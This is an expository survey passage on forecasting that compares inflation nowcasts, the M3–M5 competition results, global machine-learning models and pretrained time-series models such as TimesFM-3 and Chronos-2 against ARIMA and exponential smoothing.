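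The US results are similar. MIDAS had the same petrol and oil prices as the Knotek–Zaman model, but its error fell by only 2% between the last day of the previous month and day 8. The factor model had more data and its error fell by 13%. Researchers can easily set up a rival model less carefully than their own. Knotek and Zaman partly avoided this problem by also comparing their model with the results that the economist Michele Modugno had reported for a factor model with 27 series. For year-on-year CPI inflation from 2001 to 2011, on the day after a CPI release, the RMSE was 0.53 for the random walk, 0.23 for Modugno's model and 0.16 for theirs.

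Nonlinear methods haven't improved much on linear ones. *Nowcasting Inflation*, a later survey by Knotek and Zaman (2024), discusses a random forest by Clark and colleagues (2022) that uses 150 variables and fits a linear regression in each leaf instead of taking an average. The forest beat simple benchmarks and was about as accurate as the Cleveland model, which by then used ten series. For Brazil, Schnorrenberger and colleagues (2024) found that penalised linear regressions nowcast monthly inflation better than forests and other tree methods.

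More data of the same kind doesn't always help either. Aparicio and Bertolotto (2020) collected huge numbers of online prices. They found no significant improvement over models with ordinary fuel prices for the current month's US CPI, but large gains for quarterly US inflation. *Nowcasting the Italian consumer price index using online prices and machine learning* (Bacco, Laureti and colleagues, 2026) concludes that web prices usefully complement official statistics, especially in volatile periods. *Crumbs Make a Loaf* (2026) applies the idea to Maltese food inflation, using 2.2 million daily supermarket prices.

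The most accurate nowcasts in both the US and German studies are largely univariate. The Cleveland model uses a twelve-month average to estimate core and food, and autoregressions cover most of the German basket. Fresh data replace the univariate forecast only for components that have such data. A forecaster with an ARIMA model could do something similar by forecasting petrol separately.

### Professional forecasters and the current quarter

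Surveys of professional forecasters also provide recent information, since respondents read the news. Ang, Bekaert and Wei (2006), in *Do Macro Variables, Asset Markets, or Surveys Forecast Inflation Better?*, found that surveys forecast US inflation better than ARIMA models, regressions on measures of economic activity, and models based on interest rates.

Why forecasters beat the models isn't obvious. Faust and Wright (2013), in *Forecasting Inflation*, compared many methods and also found that surveys beat models, often by a wide margin. They then took only the survey's current-quarter estimate and long-run forecast and drew a smooth path between them. This path was competitive with the full survey forecast and at least about as good as the models, so the forecasters' views about the quarters in between added little.

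The starting point can matter a lot. Suppose inflation was 3% last quarter and the long-run forecast is 2%. A model that closes half the gap each quarter forecasts 2.5% for the current quarter, while the survey respondents, who have seen energy prices jump, forecast 5%.

| | Current quarter | 1 quarter later | 2 quarters later | 3 quarters later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting from last quarter's figure | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
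| Starting from the survey's nowcast | 5.0 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 2.4 |

The forecasts differ by 2.5 points in the current quarter but by about 0.3 points three quarters later. Faust and Wright's test doesn't separate the effect of the nowcast from that of the long-run forecast, since both come from the survey, but the nowcast must matter most at the start of the forecast path and the long-run forecast at the end.

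A model that uses current prices can match survey respondents' knowledge of the present, at least for headline inflation. On the dates of the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, the Cleveland model's RMSE for quarterly CPI inflation was 0.98, compared with 1.38 for the survey's median. For core inflation, the two were about equal. In the first half of the quarter, the Federal Reserve staff's error for headline CPI inflation was 17% lower than the model's, but the difference was not statistically significant.

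### How fast the gain fades

Today's petrol price reveals little about petrol price changes two months from now. In the earlier petrol example, if monthly surprises are independent, knowing this month's price cuts the RMSE for this month's inflation rate by 55% and doesn't help at all with next month's monthly rate. The year-on-year rate keeps some of the benefit, because this month's price change stays in it for a year. Its forecast error is the sum of the surprises in all the months not yet known:

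| Month being forecast | RMSE without petrol data | RMSE with this month's petrol price | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current month | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Next month | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.77 |
| 2 months later | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.86 |
| 5 months later | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.93 |
| 11 months later | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.97 |

Oil prices extend the gain a little, because petrol prices take time to follow them. Leaving oil out of the Cleveland model raised its quarterly CPI error by 11% in the first half of the quarter and 2% in the second. The model uses the latest oil price to predict petrol prices only one month ahead. When Knotek and Zaman used it to predict later months too, the nowcasts became slightly worse.

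Comparing the model with the Blue Chip survey of business economists shows the same thing in real data. The survey takes place early in each month, so for the first quarter it produces nowcasts in January, February, March and April. The last comes just before the quarter's final CPI figure. The table gives Knotek and Zaman's RMSEs for quarterly CPI inflation at an annual rate, from 1999 to 2022.

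| Survey month | Blue Chip | Cleveland model | Model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month of the quarter | 1.96 | 1.86 | 5% |
| Second month | 1.52 | 1.28 | 16% |
| Third month | 0.85 | 0.54 | 37% |
| Month after the quarter | 0.43 | 0.26 | 38% |

The model's error is seven times larger at the start of the quarter than after its end, and its lead over the economists is small early in the quarter. The indicators that beat an autoregression for euro-area GDP growth one quarter ahead must have helped in a different way, because the models that included them used only data from completed quarters.

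## Training one model on many series: the forecasting competitions

The forecasters in the previous sections fitted their models to one target at a time. Even the German study of scanner prices estimated a separate regression for each product. A company that sells thousands of products can instead train a single global model on all their sales histories, which gives a large model far more data. Most of the evidence on whether this works comes from forecasting competitions, in which organisers publish many series, withhold the latest values and score everyone's forecasts against them. The best known are the M competitions, which the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis has led since 1982.

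### Coefficients and observations

Suppose a neural network takes the last N values of a series as inputs and has one hidden layer of 2N + 1 units. Each hidden unit has N weights and a constant. The output has another 2N + 1 weights and a constant, so the total number of coefficients is

(2N + 1)(N + 2) + 1

With five inputs, the network has 78 coefficients. A monthly series with 100 observations provides 95 training examples, or about one per coefficient, because the first five months can only serve as inputs. The ARIMA model for Australian visitor numbers in the earlier example had five coefficients and 240 months of data.

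With 24 inputs, enough to cover two seasonal cycles, the network has 1,275 coefficients, too many to estimate from one ordinary monthly series. The table shows the effect of pooling, using the counts that *ModelRadar* (Cerqueira, Roque and Soares, 2025) gives for the monthly series of the M3 and M4 competitions. The table excludes the last 12 months of each series, which are kept for testing.

| Training data | Examples | Examples per coefficient |
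|---|---|---|
| One M3 monthly series of average length | 81 | 0.06 |
| All 1,428 M3 monthly series | 116,000 | 91 |
| All 48,000 M4 monthly series | 9.5 million | 7,500 |

The global network is also the smaller model overall. A separate five-coefficient ARIMA for each of the 48,000 series adds up to 240,000 coefficients.

The benefit is smaller than the table suggests, because series that move together repeat much of the same information. Pooling also assumes that one formula suits every series. Suppose one product's sales follow an AR(1) with φ = 0.9 and another's with φ = 0.1, and the forecaster rescales both to the same variance. A single AR(1) fitted to both would have φ = 0.5. Its one-step RMSE would be 36% higher than the right model's for the first product and 8% higher for the second. A nonlinear model with a long window of past values can avoid much of this loss, because it can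 infer from the window whether a series' deviations tend to last. Global models therefore need to be more complex than local ones, and pooling gives them enough data to support the added complexity.

### Neural networks on single series: the M3 data

The first large tests of machine learning in this field used a separate model for each series. In *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods*, Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2018) fitted ten machine-learning methods and eight statistical ones to each of 1,045 monthly series from the M3 competition. They began the study after they couldn't get the details needed to replicate a neural-network paper with very accurate forecasts of share prices.

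M3 itself, whose results appeared in 2000, had 3,003 series and one automated neural network. The organisers scored it by the symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE), which divides each miss by the average size of the forecast and the actual value:

sMAPE = (100%/h) × Σ |yₜ − ŷₜ| / ((|yₜ| + |ŷₜ|)/2)

Here ŷₜ is the forecast and the sum runs over the h periods being forecast. If the actual value is 100, a forecast of 110 scores 9.5% and a forecast of 90 scores 10.5%, so the measure isn't symmetric. If the actual value is zero, any nonzero forecast scores 200%, however close it is.

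The M3 network was about as accurate as the ARIMA entry. Its sMAPE was 9.0% one step ahead and 14.1% over all horizons up to 18 steps, compared with 9.2% and 14.0% for ARIMA. The Theta method, which is equivalent to simple exponential smoothing with a constant drift, was more accurate than both, at 8.4% and 13.0%.

In their 2018 study, Makridakis and colleagues held out the last 18 months of each series and ran two tests. In the one-step test, each forecast used the actual data up to the month before. In the multi-step test, the methods forecast all 18 months from a single date. Of the networks, only the two best went on to the multi-step test. The table gives sMAPE in percent, and "seasonal naive" means a random walk adjusted for seasonality.

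| Method | One month ahead | Months 1–6 | Months 7–12 | Months 13–18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 7.19 | 8.93 | 11.08 | 13.84 |
| Exponential smoothing, automatic | 7.12 | 9.07 | 10.98 | 13.74 |
| Theta | 7.23 | 8.96 | 10.53 | 13.19 |
| Seasonal naive | 8.58 | 10.78 | 12.46 | 15.08 |
| Bayesian neural network | 8.17 | 9.39 | 12.08 | 14.80 |
| Ordinary neural network | 8.39 | 9.53 | 12.34 | 15.00 |
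| LSTM | 11.67 | | | |

One month ahead, ARIMA's error was 12% lower than the best network's. Eight of the ten machine-learning methods were less accurate than even the seasonal naive forecast. In the multi-step test, ARIMA's lead over the best network was 5% to 8%. Training a separate network for each horizon gave worse forecasts than iterating a one-month network, in line with the earlier evidence on linear models.

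Makridakis and colleagues slightly overstated their results when they concluded that statistical methods dominated on both of their measures and at every horizon. By MASE, the Bayesian network scored 1.20 for months 13 to 18, a little better than automatic exponential smoothing at 1.21, though worse than ARIMA and Theta at 1.17. But the study gave machine learning some help, because the researchers chose the data preparation method that made the ordinary network most accurate on the same 18 months they used for the test.

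The networks overfitted, as expected from their number of coefficients. The LSTM had six units and about 200 coefficients, fitted to roughly 100 months of data. Its squared error on the training data was 29% lower than ARIMA's, but its one-month-ahead sMAPE was 62% higher.

### The reply: sample size

Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2019), in *Machine Learning vs Statistical Methods for Time Series Forecasting*, argued that the 2018 result holds only for very short series. They collected 90 series from fields such as health care, physics and economics, and cut each to 1,000 observations. They fitted ten methods to the first 18 observations of each series, made forecasts, and repeated this with one more observation each time until the data ran out. This is a fairly clean test because it uses the same series at every sample size.

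The statistical methods ranked better with up to 144 observations, the length of the longest series in the 2018 study. With more data, the machine-learning methods ranked better at forecasting one step ahead but only matched the statistical methods in the 18-step test.

The differences were small. The table gives each method's rank among the ten, averaged over all series and sample sizes, so a typical method would score 5.5.

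| Method | One step ahead | 18 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based regression trees | 5.11 | 4.95 |
| ARIMA | 5.26 | 4.77 |
| Random forest | 5.39 | 5.74 |
| Penalised linear regression | 5.54 | 4.97 |

Ranks also don't show the size of the errors, so a method can rank first on most series and still make a few very inaccurate forecasts. Cerqueira and colleagues left out neural networks, which had done badly with short series in 2018, and counted penalised linear regression as machine learning. They suggest that the machine-learning methods may need even more data to forecast 18 steps ahead, or that iterating one-step forecasts may have made these methods less accurate.

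They advise forecasters to collect as much data as possible. That is practical for sensor readings or electricity loads, but 1,000 months of inflation data would take 83 years to collect. With monthly or quarterly data, the only quick way to enlarge the training sample is to pool several series.

### M4: a hybrid wins and pure machine learning loses

The fourth competition took place in 2018. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020), in *The M4 Competition*, compare 61 methods on its 100,000 series, most of them yearly, quarterly or monthly. Researchers still test new models on these series in 2026. The organisers ranked the entries by the overall weighted average (OWA), which compares a method with the seasonal naive forecast on two measures:

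OWA = ½ × (sMAPE / sMAPE of seasonal naive + MASE / MASE of seasonal naive)

Both measures are averages over all the series. The MASE here uses a seasonal naive forecast in its denominator. An OWA below 1 means the method beats the seasonal naive forecast on average. In the 2018 study, over all 18 months, ARIMA had an sMAPE of 11.28% and a MASE of 0.89, compared with 12.77% and 1.05 for the seasonal naive forecast. The ratios are 0.88 and 0.85, so ARIMA's OWA is their average, about 0.87, compared with 0.92 for the best network.

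SAS's *M4 forecasting competition results and commentary* (2020) reports that all six pure machine-learning entries in M4 were less accurate than a benchmark that combined three simple time-series methods. The University of Nicosia's *The M competitions and their far reaching contributions* reports that 12 of the 17 most accurate entries were combinations of mostly statistical methods.

The two best entries both used machine learning across many series, but neither relied on it alone:

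- Slawek Smyl of Uber won with a hybrid of exponential smoothing and an LSTM. Exponential smoothing estimates the level and seasonal pattern of each series separately. The program divides the data by both, so that all the series are on a common scale, and a network trained across many series forecasts what remains. Multiplying by the level and seasonal pattern gives the final forecast. Its sMAPE was almost 10% better than the combination benchmark's.
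- Pablo Montero-Manso and colleagues came second with a learned combination. They calculated features of each series, such as the strength of its trend and seasonality, and trained boosted trees to turn these into weights for the forecasts of standard statistical methods. The trees never forecast a series directly.

These results support pooling, but the gain over a well-chosen statistical combination was small. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020), in *The M5 Accuracy competition*, note that the median of four statistical methods was about as accurate as both winning entries. They add that most M4 series were largely unrelated and covered different dates, which limits what a global model can learn.

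*Forecasting with sktime* (2020), a paper on a software package, reports that simple machine-learning methods beat the statistical ones on the hourly series in the M4 data and came close to the M4 winner. Hourly series are much longer than typical monthly ones, so this result fits the argument about sample size.

### M5: boosted trees on Walmart sales

The fifth competition, in 2020, was much closer to ideal for a global model. Walmart supplied daily unit sales of 3,049 products in ten US stores, which made 30,490 series covering about five years. Teams also received prices, a calendar of holidays and events, and the dates on which shoppers could use food-assistance benefits. They had to forecast the next 28 days.

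The organisers scored the forecasts for single products in single stores and for eleven levels of totals, such as all sales in a store or a state. They used a squared-error version of MASE, which divides the mean squared forecast error by the mean squared error of a one-step naive forecast on the training data and takes the square root of the result. Absolute errors would have favoured forecasts close to zero, because there were many days without sales. Within each level, series with higher revenue had more weight, and all twelve levels counted equally.

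Only 415 of the 5,507 teams (7.5%) beat the best benchmark, which automatically chose an exponential smoothing model for each product in each store. Simple exponential smoothing, which ignores weekly seasonality, was far less accurate. Fewer than half of the teams beat the plain naive forecast. Another 257 teams would have beaten the best benchmark if they had chosen their most accurate submission as their final one.

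The winner, a South Korean undergraduate with little forecasting experience, used LightGBM, a fast program for boosted trees. The student trained separate models on pooled data from each store, each product category within a store and each department within a store. Half of the 220 models used their own earlier forecasts as inputs, and half did not. The forecast for each product in each store was the simple average of six models' forecasts. Most of the top 50 teams whose methods are known also used LightGBM, and the third-placed team averaged the forecasts of 43 LSTM-based networks.

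The table compares the winner with two benchmarks. The ARIMA model forecast total sales using special events and benefit dates as extra inputs, and the organisers split its forecast among products according to their recent shares. Lower scores are better.

| Level | Number of series | Winner | Exponential smoothing | ARIMA with extra inputs | Winner's lead over exponential smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
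| All sales | 1 | 0.199 | 0.426 | 0.374 | 53% |
| Store | 10 | 0.400 | 0.580 | 0.638 | 31% |
| Department in one store | 70 | 0.573 | 0.728 | 0.787 | 21% |
| Product, all stores | 3,049 | 0.966 | 1.012 | 1.019 | 5% |
| Product in one store | 30,490 | 0.884 | 0.915 | 0.912 | 3% |
| Average of all 12 levels | | 0.520 | 0.671 | 0.691 | 22% |

The winning method's lead is huge for total sales and tiny for a single product in one store, even though the same models produced both forecasts. This is because independent errors largely cancel in a total, while shared errors add up. Suppose 1,000 products each have an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 unit, plus a shared error with a standard deviation of 0.1 units, perhaps because the model ignores public holidays. In the total, the standard deviation is about 32 units for the independent errors and 100 for the shared error. A model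 that removes the shared error cuts the RMSE by 0.5% for one product and by 70% for the total. A manager ordering one cereal for one shop would therefore have gained little from the winning method.

### Pooling, covariates or nonlinearity?

All five winning teams used pooling, outside variables and nonlinear models together, so we can't tell from their scores how much each contributed. The organisers' own benchmarks give some indication.

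Adding the two outside variables made the ARIMA forecasts 13% more accurate on average and the exponential smoothing forecasts 6% more accurate. The gain was largest for total sales and disappeared for single products, partly because these models forecast only the total. The second-placed team's boosted trees used calendar effects and prices as inputs, but not past sales. The team then adjusted the trend in the trees' forecasts with a neural network trained on past sales.

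Pooling without outside variables did little to improve accuracy. A global neural network was 1.6% more accurate than separate networks for each series, and a global random forest was 5% less accurate than separate forests. But this was a weak test of pooling, because the global models trained on only three short windows from each series, about 91,000 of the tens of millions of examples available. The separate models also had plenty of observations, with up to five years of daily data each.

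Makridakis and colleagues attribute much of the winner's advantage to better modelling of seasonality and outside variables, and the rest probably to pooling and nonlinearity. That seems a fair reading, but measuring each factor's contribution would require rerunning the winning method with one factor removed at a time.

### Accuracy and computing cost

M5 scored the teams on a single four-week period. In *Wielding Occam's razor*, Petropoulos, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2022) tested a simplified version of the winning method on the same Walmart data over 13 consecutive four-week periods. They forecast only sales of single products in single stores and gave every series equal weight. Exponential smoothing had an average error of 0.713 and the simplified method's LightGBM models 0.717, so the winner's 3% lead at this level disappeared. The simplified version left out the winner's iterated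 models, and its listed inputs don't include prices, which may have made it somewhat less accurate.

The study's other test used 50,045 monthly series from the first, third and fourth M competitions, with forecasts up to 18 months ahead. The data are mostly from business and economics and include no outside variables. The researchers trained a single LightGBM model on about 8.8 million examples from all the series. For ARIMA, they tried every model with p + q + P + Q up to a set limit. For exponential smoothing, they kept only eight of the usual 19 model types.

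| Method | MASE | Seconds per series |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing, eight types | 0.942 | 0.37 |
| ARIMA, size up to 2 | 0.938 | 0.14 |
| ARIMA, size up to 4 | 0.931 | 4.28 |
| ARIMA, size up to 8 | 0.941 | 255 |
| LightGBM | 0.921 | 7.72 |

LightGBM's error was 2.2% lower than that of exponential smoothing and 1.1% lower than that of the best ARIMA. (The study's text swaps these two figures, but its scores imply this order.) LightGBM took 21 times as long as exponential smoothing and almost twice as long as the best ARIMA. Small ARIMA models were nearly as accurate in a fraction of the time, and searching among very large ones made the forecasts worse. The exhaustive search also exaggerates the time ARIMA needs, because Hyndman and Khandakar's stepwise algorithm tries far fewer models.

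A lead of 1% to 2% is small for a model trained on millions of examples. The series came from many unrelated sources, so the lead is roughly what a model gains from pooling without related series or outside variables.

Whether the cost matters depends on the user. Petropoulos and colleagues estimate that forecasting a billion product-store combinations would cost Walmart about $9,850 in computing time with LightGBM and $5,800 with the reduced exponential smoothing. Weekly forecasts would cost about $210,000 a year more with LightGBM. For a company of that size, even a very small improvement in stock levels would pay for this, but LightGBM would have to produce one.

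### Splitting accuracy by horizon and other conditions

The competitions rank methods by one average score, but in *ModelRadar*, Cerqueira and colleagues break the scores down. They tested 24 methods on 75,797 monthly and quarterly series, about 95% from M4 and the rest from M1, M3 and a tourism dataset, forecasting one year ahead. They fitted the statistical methods to each series separately and trained each machine-learning method on all series of the same frequency in a dataset, without outside variables.

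NHITS, a neural network that produces the whole forecast path at once, had the lowest average sMAPE. Automatic exponential smoothing came a close second. The order changed with the conditions:

| Condition | Most accurate method or methods |
|---|---|
| First period ahead | Exponential smoothing and Theta |
| Last period ahead (one year) | NHITS |
| Series that needed no differencing | Theta |
| Series that needed differencing | NHITS |
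| Observations far outside the expected range | Exponential smoothing, Theta and one transformer network beat NHITS |
| The 10% of series that were hardest for the seasonal naive forecast | Simple exponential smoothing |
| Each method's own worst 10% of series | NHITS |

As in other studies, the global networks lost at the first step and won at longer horizons. This result is more convincing than most of the inflation evidence because it rests on tens of thousands of series. The networks had plenty of data, so the persistence of the series can explain their loss at the first step more easily than a shortage of observations can.

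The gap between the top methods was often too small to matter. When differences under 10% counted as ties, NHITS and exponential smoothing tied on a large share of the series.

The ARIMA scores in this study deserve little weight because the researchers cut its model search to 20 steps to save time. ARIMA had the highest average error of the ten methods they examined in detail. The table's rows for outliers and for the hardest series are of limited use for choosing a method in advance. Nobody knows beforehand which observations will be outliers, and the hardest series are those on which the seasonal naive forecast turned out worst. A forecaster would have to estimate both from past data.

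### Does the horizon still matter?

Machine learning's clearest win was in M5, where the series were closely related and the outside variables were informative. When trained on many series without outside variables, it beat ARIMA by about 1% in the test on monthly series, and in *ModelRadar* its lead depended on the horizon. When trained on one short series at a time, it lost at nearly every horizon.

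The M5 organisers report the error of the top 50 teams for each of the 28 forecast days. It stayed fairly constant for most sales totals and grew with the horizon for single products. The organisers do not give the benchmark's error by day, so it is unclear whether the winner was already ahead on day one.

The horizon should matter less in this setting because the M5 teams knew the prices and the calendar for all 28 days in advance, as a retailer would. They could allow for a holiday on the last day as easily as one on the first. Only the benefit of knowing the latest sales should shrink as the horizon lengthens, as the gain from petrol prices did in the inflation nowcasts.

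Macroeconomic forecasters rarely have either advantage. A country has one inflation rate and at most a few hundred price components, and nobody knows next year's oil price or unemployment rate.

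## Pretrained forecasting models against ARIMA

A forecaster with one short series and no others to pool it with can still use a pretrained forecasting model. These models have been trained on a huge collection of other series and return a forecast in a fraction of a second. Google's TimesFM-3, released on 31 August 2026, has 330 million parameters, and Amazon's Chronos-2, from 2025, has 120 million.

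A pretrained model's coefficients stay fixed when users apply it to a new series, so it can't overfit that series the way the LSTMs did in the tests on M3 data. But the patterns it learned from web traffic, electricity meters and shop sales may not carry over to the new series.

### From a new series to a forecast

*t0* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026), a report on a competing model of the same name, describes the design that most current models share. Suppose a museum wants to forecast its visitors for the next twelve months from 240 months of past figures.

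1. **Normalise.** The software puts every series on a similar scale. Chronos-2 subtracts the series' mean μ, divides by its standard deviation σ and compresses extreme values with the function arcsinh((y − μ)/σ). If the museum averages 5,000 visitors a month with a standard deviation of 1,000, a month with 6,500 visitors becomes 1.19. A freak month with 15,000 visitors becomes 3.0 instead of 10. TimesFM-3 has its own version of this step, which also removes a straight-line trend from strongly trending series.
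2. **Cut into patches.** TimesFM-3 groups every 32 consecutive values into a patch, so 240 months make seven full patches and one half-filled one. The network converts each patch into a list of 1,280 numbers.
3. **Compare the patches.** In each layer of the network, a mechanism called attention updates every patch's numbers with a weighted average of information from other patches. The weights depend on the contents of the patches. TimesFM-3 and Chronos-2 alternate these layers with others that combine information across several series, which lets them use ticket prices or school holidays if the museum supplies them.
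4. **Predict quantiles.** For each future month, TimesFM-3 produces nine values, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the possible outcomes. It produces the whole forecast in one pass, in blocks of 64 months, so it doesn't have to feed its own forecasts back in. The median is the point forecast. In a model with Chronos-2's scaling, a median of 1.0 would convert back to 5,000 + 1,000 × sinh(1.0), or about 6,175 visitors.

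(The original Chronos, from 2024, worked more like a language model. It sorted values into bins and predicted the next bin.)

During pretraining, the developers hide the last part of a training series and adjust the network's coefficients to forecast it better. They score each quantile with the pinball loss. For a forecast q of the 90th percentile, the loss is 0.9(y − q) if the outcome y is above q and 0.1(q − y) if it is below. A forecast that is 100 visitors too low therefore has a loss of 90, and one that is 100 too high has a loss of 10, which pushes q up until only about one outcome in ten exceeds it. For the median, the two weights are equal, so training minimises the absolute error. This suits the pretrained models to tests that use MASE, which is based on absolute error, whereas ARIMA forecasts the mean.

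The choice between a pretrained model and ARIMA involves a trade-off between bias and noise, similar to the one in shrinkage. ARIMA estimates perhaps five coefficients from the museum's own data, so its estimates are noisy. The pretrained model adds no such noise, but its forecasts are biased if the museum's visitors behave unlike the series in the training data. Pretrained models should have the largest advantage when the history is short, because ARIMA's estimates are noisiest then.

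### When the training data include the test

A researcher can easily exclude the test data when fitting an ARIMA model, but the developers of a pretrained model choose its training data and often don't publish a full list. Brini (2026), in *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models*, checked the documentation of nine pretrained models. For Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM-2.5 and a small model called TTM, the published lists of training data cover only an earlier release.

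A pretrained model tested on US inflation in 2021 may have been trained on the figures it has to forecast. Even if it wasn't, its training data may include British inflation for the same year, or the jump in web searches about rising prices. TimesFM-3's training data include Google search volumes up to the end of 2022 and Wikipedia page views up to November 2023. An ARIMA model fitted to data up to 2020 uses no information from after that year.

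*Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) cites a count by Marcel Meyer and co-authors (2025), who found that only about 6% of 401 datasets used to test 22 pretrained models had never been part of any model's training data. Even a 0.1% overlap between training and test data could change the mean percentage error by 8 to 29 percentage points.

Revisions to economic data are a second source of leakage. Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026) point out in *MACROCAST* that statistical offices revise their figures, often heavily. Revisions to US GDP growth average more than one percentage point at an annual rate. A model trained on the final figures has therefore learned from data that were not available when the forecast was due.

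The two main public rankings of pretrained models, GIFT-Eval and fev-bench, are hard to interpret. The training collection behind TimesFM-3 leaves out the GIFT-Eval test datasets, but the same series could still appear in other collections. Both rankings include automatic ARIMA as a baseline, but their headline scores are relative to the seasonal naive forecast. In September 2026, Meyer and colleagues' larger model, t0-beta, ranked third among the pretrained models on GIFT-Eval. Its continuous ranked probability score, which measures error across the whole forecast distribution, was 53% below the seasonal naive forecast's. A lead over the seasonal naive forecast overstates the lead over ARIMA. In Ebrahim and colleagues' tests on real monthly series, for example, ARIMA's own error was 28% below the seasonal naive forecast's.

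### A test on simulated series

Ebrahim and colleagues avoided the leak by simulating their own data, which didn't exist when developers trained the models. With simulated data, the researcher also knows the true process. Chu, Szeto and Chung (2026) compared six pretrained models with SARIMA on influenza surveillance data from Hong Kong. Ebrahim and colleagues note that comparisons like this can't show why a model wins, because nobody knows what process generated the cases.

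The 7,200 simulated series comprised 200 for each combination of nine processes and four lengths (24, 48, 96 and 200 observations). Each method forecast the next 12 values. Settings for the classical methods were selected automatically, using Hyndman and Khandakar's procedure for ARIMA. When the data had a 12-month season, the classical methods received that information, while TimesFM-3 received only the raw numbers. Ebrahim and colleagues fixed the design before producing any forecasts.

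The table gives TimesFM-3's average MASE divided by ARIMA's, calculated from their results. Below 1, TimesFM-3 was more accurate.

| Process | 24 observations | 48 | 96 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR(1) | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| ARMA(1,1) | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.01 |
| ARIMA(1,1,1) with drift | 0.88 | 0.91 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| AR(1) with changing volatility | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Seasonal ARIMA | 0.58 | 1.28 | 1.27 | 1.31 |
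| Exponential smoothing with trend and season | 0.73 | 1.14 | 1.04 | 1.10 |
| Sudden jump in level | 1.01 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 1.01 |
| Growth towards a ceiling | 1.05 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| Sporadic sales, mostly zeros | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

TimesFM-3 was significantly more accurate in 11 of the 36 combinations and ARIMA in 9. The other 16 showed no clear difference, although the test would probably have missed gaps smaller than about 6%.

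In the first four rows, ARIMA is the right kind of model for the series' average behaviour, yet TimesFM-3 was slightly ahead with 24 observations. This is consistent with the earlier argument that nothing can beat the true model, because the ARIMA model had to be identified from those 24 observations. When Ebrahim and colleagues gave ARIMA the correct orders (p, d and q), so that only the coefficients had to be estimated, it beat TimesFM-3 in 15 of the 16 combinations with ARIMA data. With 24 observations, having to choose the orders raised ARIMA's error by 10% to 14% on the three non-seasonal ARIMA processes.

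The gaps in both directions were largest on seasonal series. With 24 monthly observations, the automatic procedure never chose a seasonal ARIMA, because two cycles are too few to fit one. Its forecasts therefore didn't account for the season, and its error was 73% higher than TimesFM-3's on the seasonal ARIMA data. With four or more cycles, it found the seasonal pattern, and its error was 21% to 24% lower than TimesFM-3's. Even the seasonal naive forecast was more accurate than TimesFM-3 on these series at every length. Giving TimesFM-3 the month of the year as an extra input raised its error in seven of eight tests.

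TimesFM-3's apparent win on sporadic sales is an artefact of MASE. About 70% of the values were zero, and TimesFM-3 forecast close to zero throughout. Forecasting exactly zero every month scored even better on MASE. On squared error, ARIMA was more accurate than TimesFM-3 at every length.

TimesFM-3 stands out more for avoiding bad results than for having the lowest error. The next table shows the median and worst of each method's 36 error ratios, where each ratio is the method's error divided by that of the best method for the same process and length.

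| Method | Median ratio | Worst ratio |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 1.01 | 1.31 |
| ARIMA | 1.03 | 2.22 |
| Average of Theta, exponential smoothing and ARIMA | 1.11 | 3.00 |
| Theta | 1.25 | 4.69 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.20 | 5.65 |

ARIMA's worst result was on the seasonal data with 24 observations. Excluding the two seasonal processes at that length lowers its worst ratio to 1.62. The comparison also depends on the seasonal naive forecast, which had the lowest error on those short seasonal series because it was given the season length. In a later variant where each classical method had to detect the season itself, the seasonal naive forecast lost this advantage, and the worst ratios were almost equal, at 1.55 for TimesFM-3 and 1.58 for ARIMA.

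Other pretrained models were less reliable than TimesFM-3. The worst ratio was 2.18 for TimesFM-2.5 and 2.75 for Chronos-2, and Chronos-2 was significantly better than ARIMA in ten comparisons and significantly worse in ten. TimesFM-3's result is therefore weak evidence about pretrained models in general.

### Forecasts up to 48 steps ahead

The methods ranked the same at every horizon up to 12 steps. Ebrahim and colleagues then regenerated the series and forecast 48 steps. The table gives the worst ratios, excluding the series that grow towards a ceiling.

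| Steps ahead | TimesFM-3 | Chronos-2 | ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 | 1.31 | 2.94 | 2.11 |
| 13–24 | 1.39 | 2.71 | 1.60 |
| 25–48 | 1.80 | 3.33 | 1.41 |

Beyond 24 steps, ARIMA did better in the worst case, though TimesFM-3 was still slightly closer to the best method in the median case. The results on the ceiling series were more worrying. With 200 observations, these series had levelled off near 200 before the forecast began, but by step 48 TimesFM-3's average forecast fell to 128 and Chronos-2's to 146. Over the 48 steps, MASE was 8.4 for TimesFM-3, 5.3 for Chronos-2, 2.5 for ARIMA and 1.1 for a forecast of no change. Ebrahim and colleagues could not establish why the models forecast a decline. A user could catch such an error by comparing the forecast with the recent level.

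In this test, the pretrained model's accuracy relative to ARIMA worsened as the horizon grew, whereas machine-learning models are usually said to do worse than simple benchmarks at short horizons and better at long ones. The result may not hold for real economic data, because the simulated series lack the links to other variables that could help at long horizons.

### Real series with short histories

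To check the result on real data, Ebrahim and colleagues forecast the official 18-month test period for 1,000 monthly series from the M4 competition. They gave each method the last 24, 48 or 96 months of history, or all of it. The table shows the average MASE, with the same denominator in every row.

| History | TimesFM-3 | Chronos-2 | ARIMA | Average of three classical methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
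| 24 months | 1.046 | 1.087 | 1.175 | 1.096 |
| 48 months | 0.961 | 0.952 | 1.019 | 0.955 |
| 96 months | 0.942 | 0.935 | 0.979 | 0.947 |
| All (median 281 months) | 0.929 | 0.917 | 0.939 | 0.929 |

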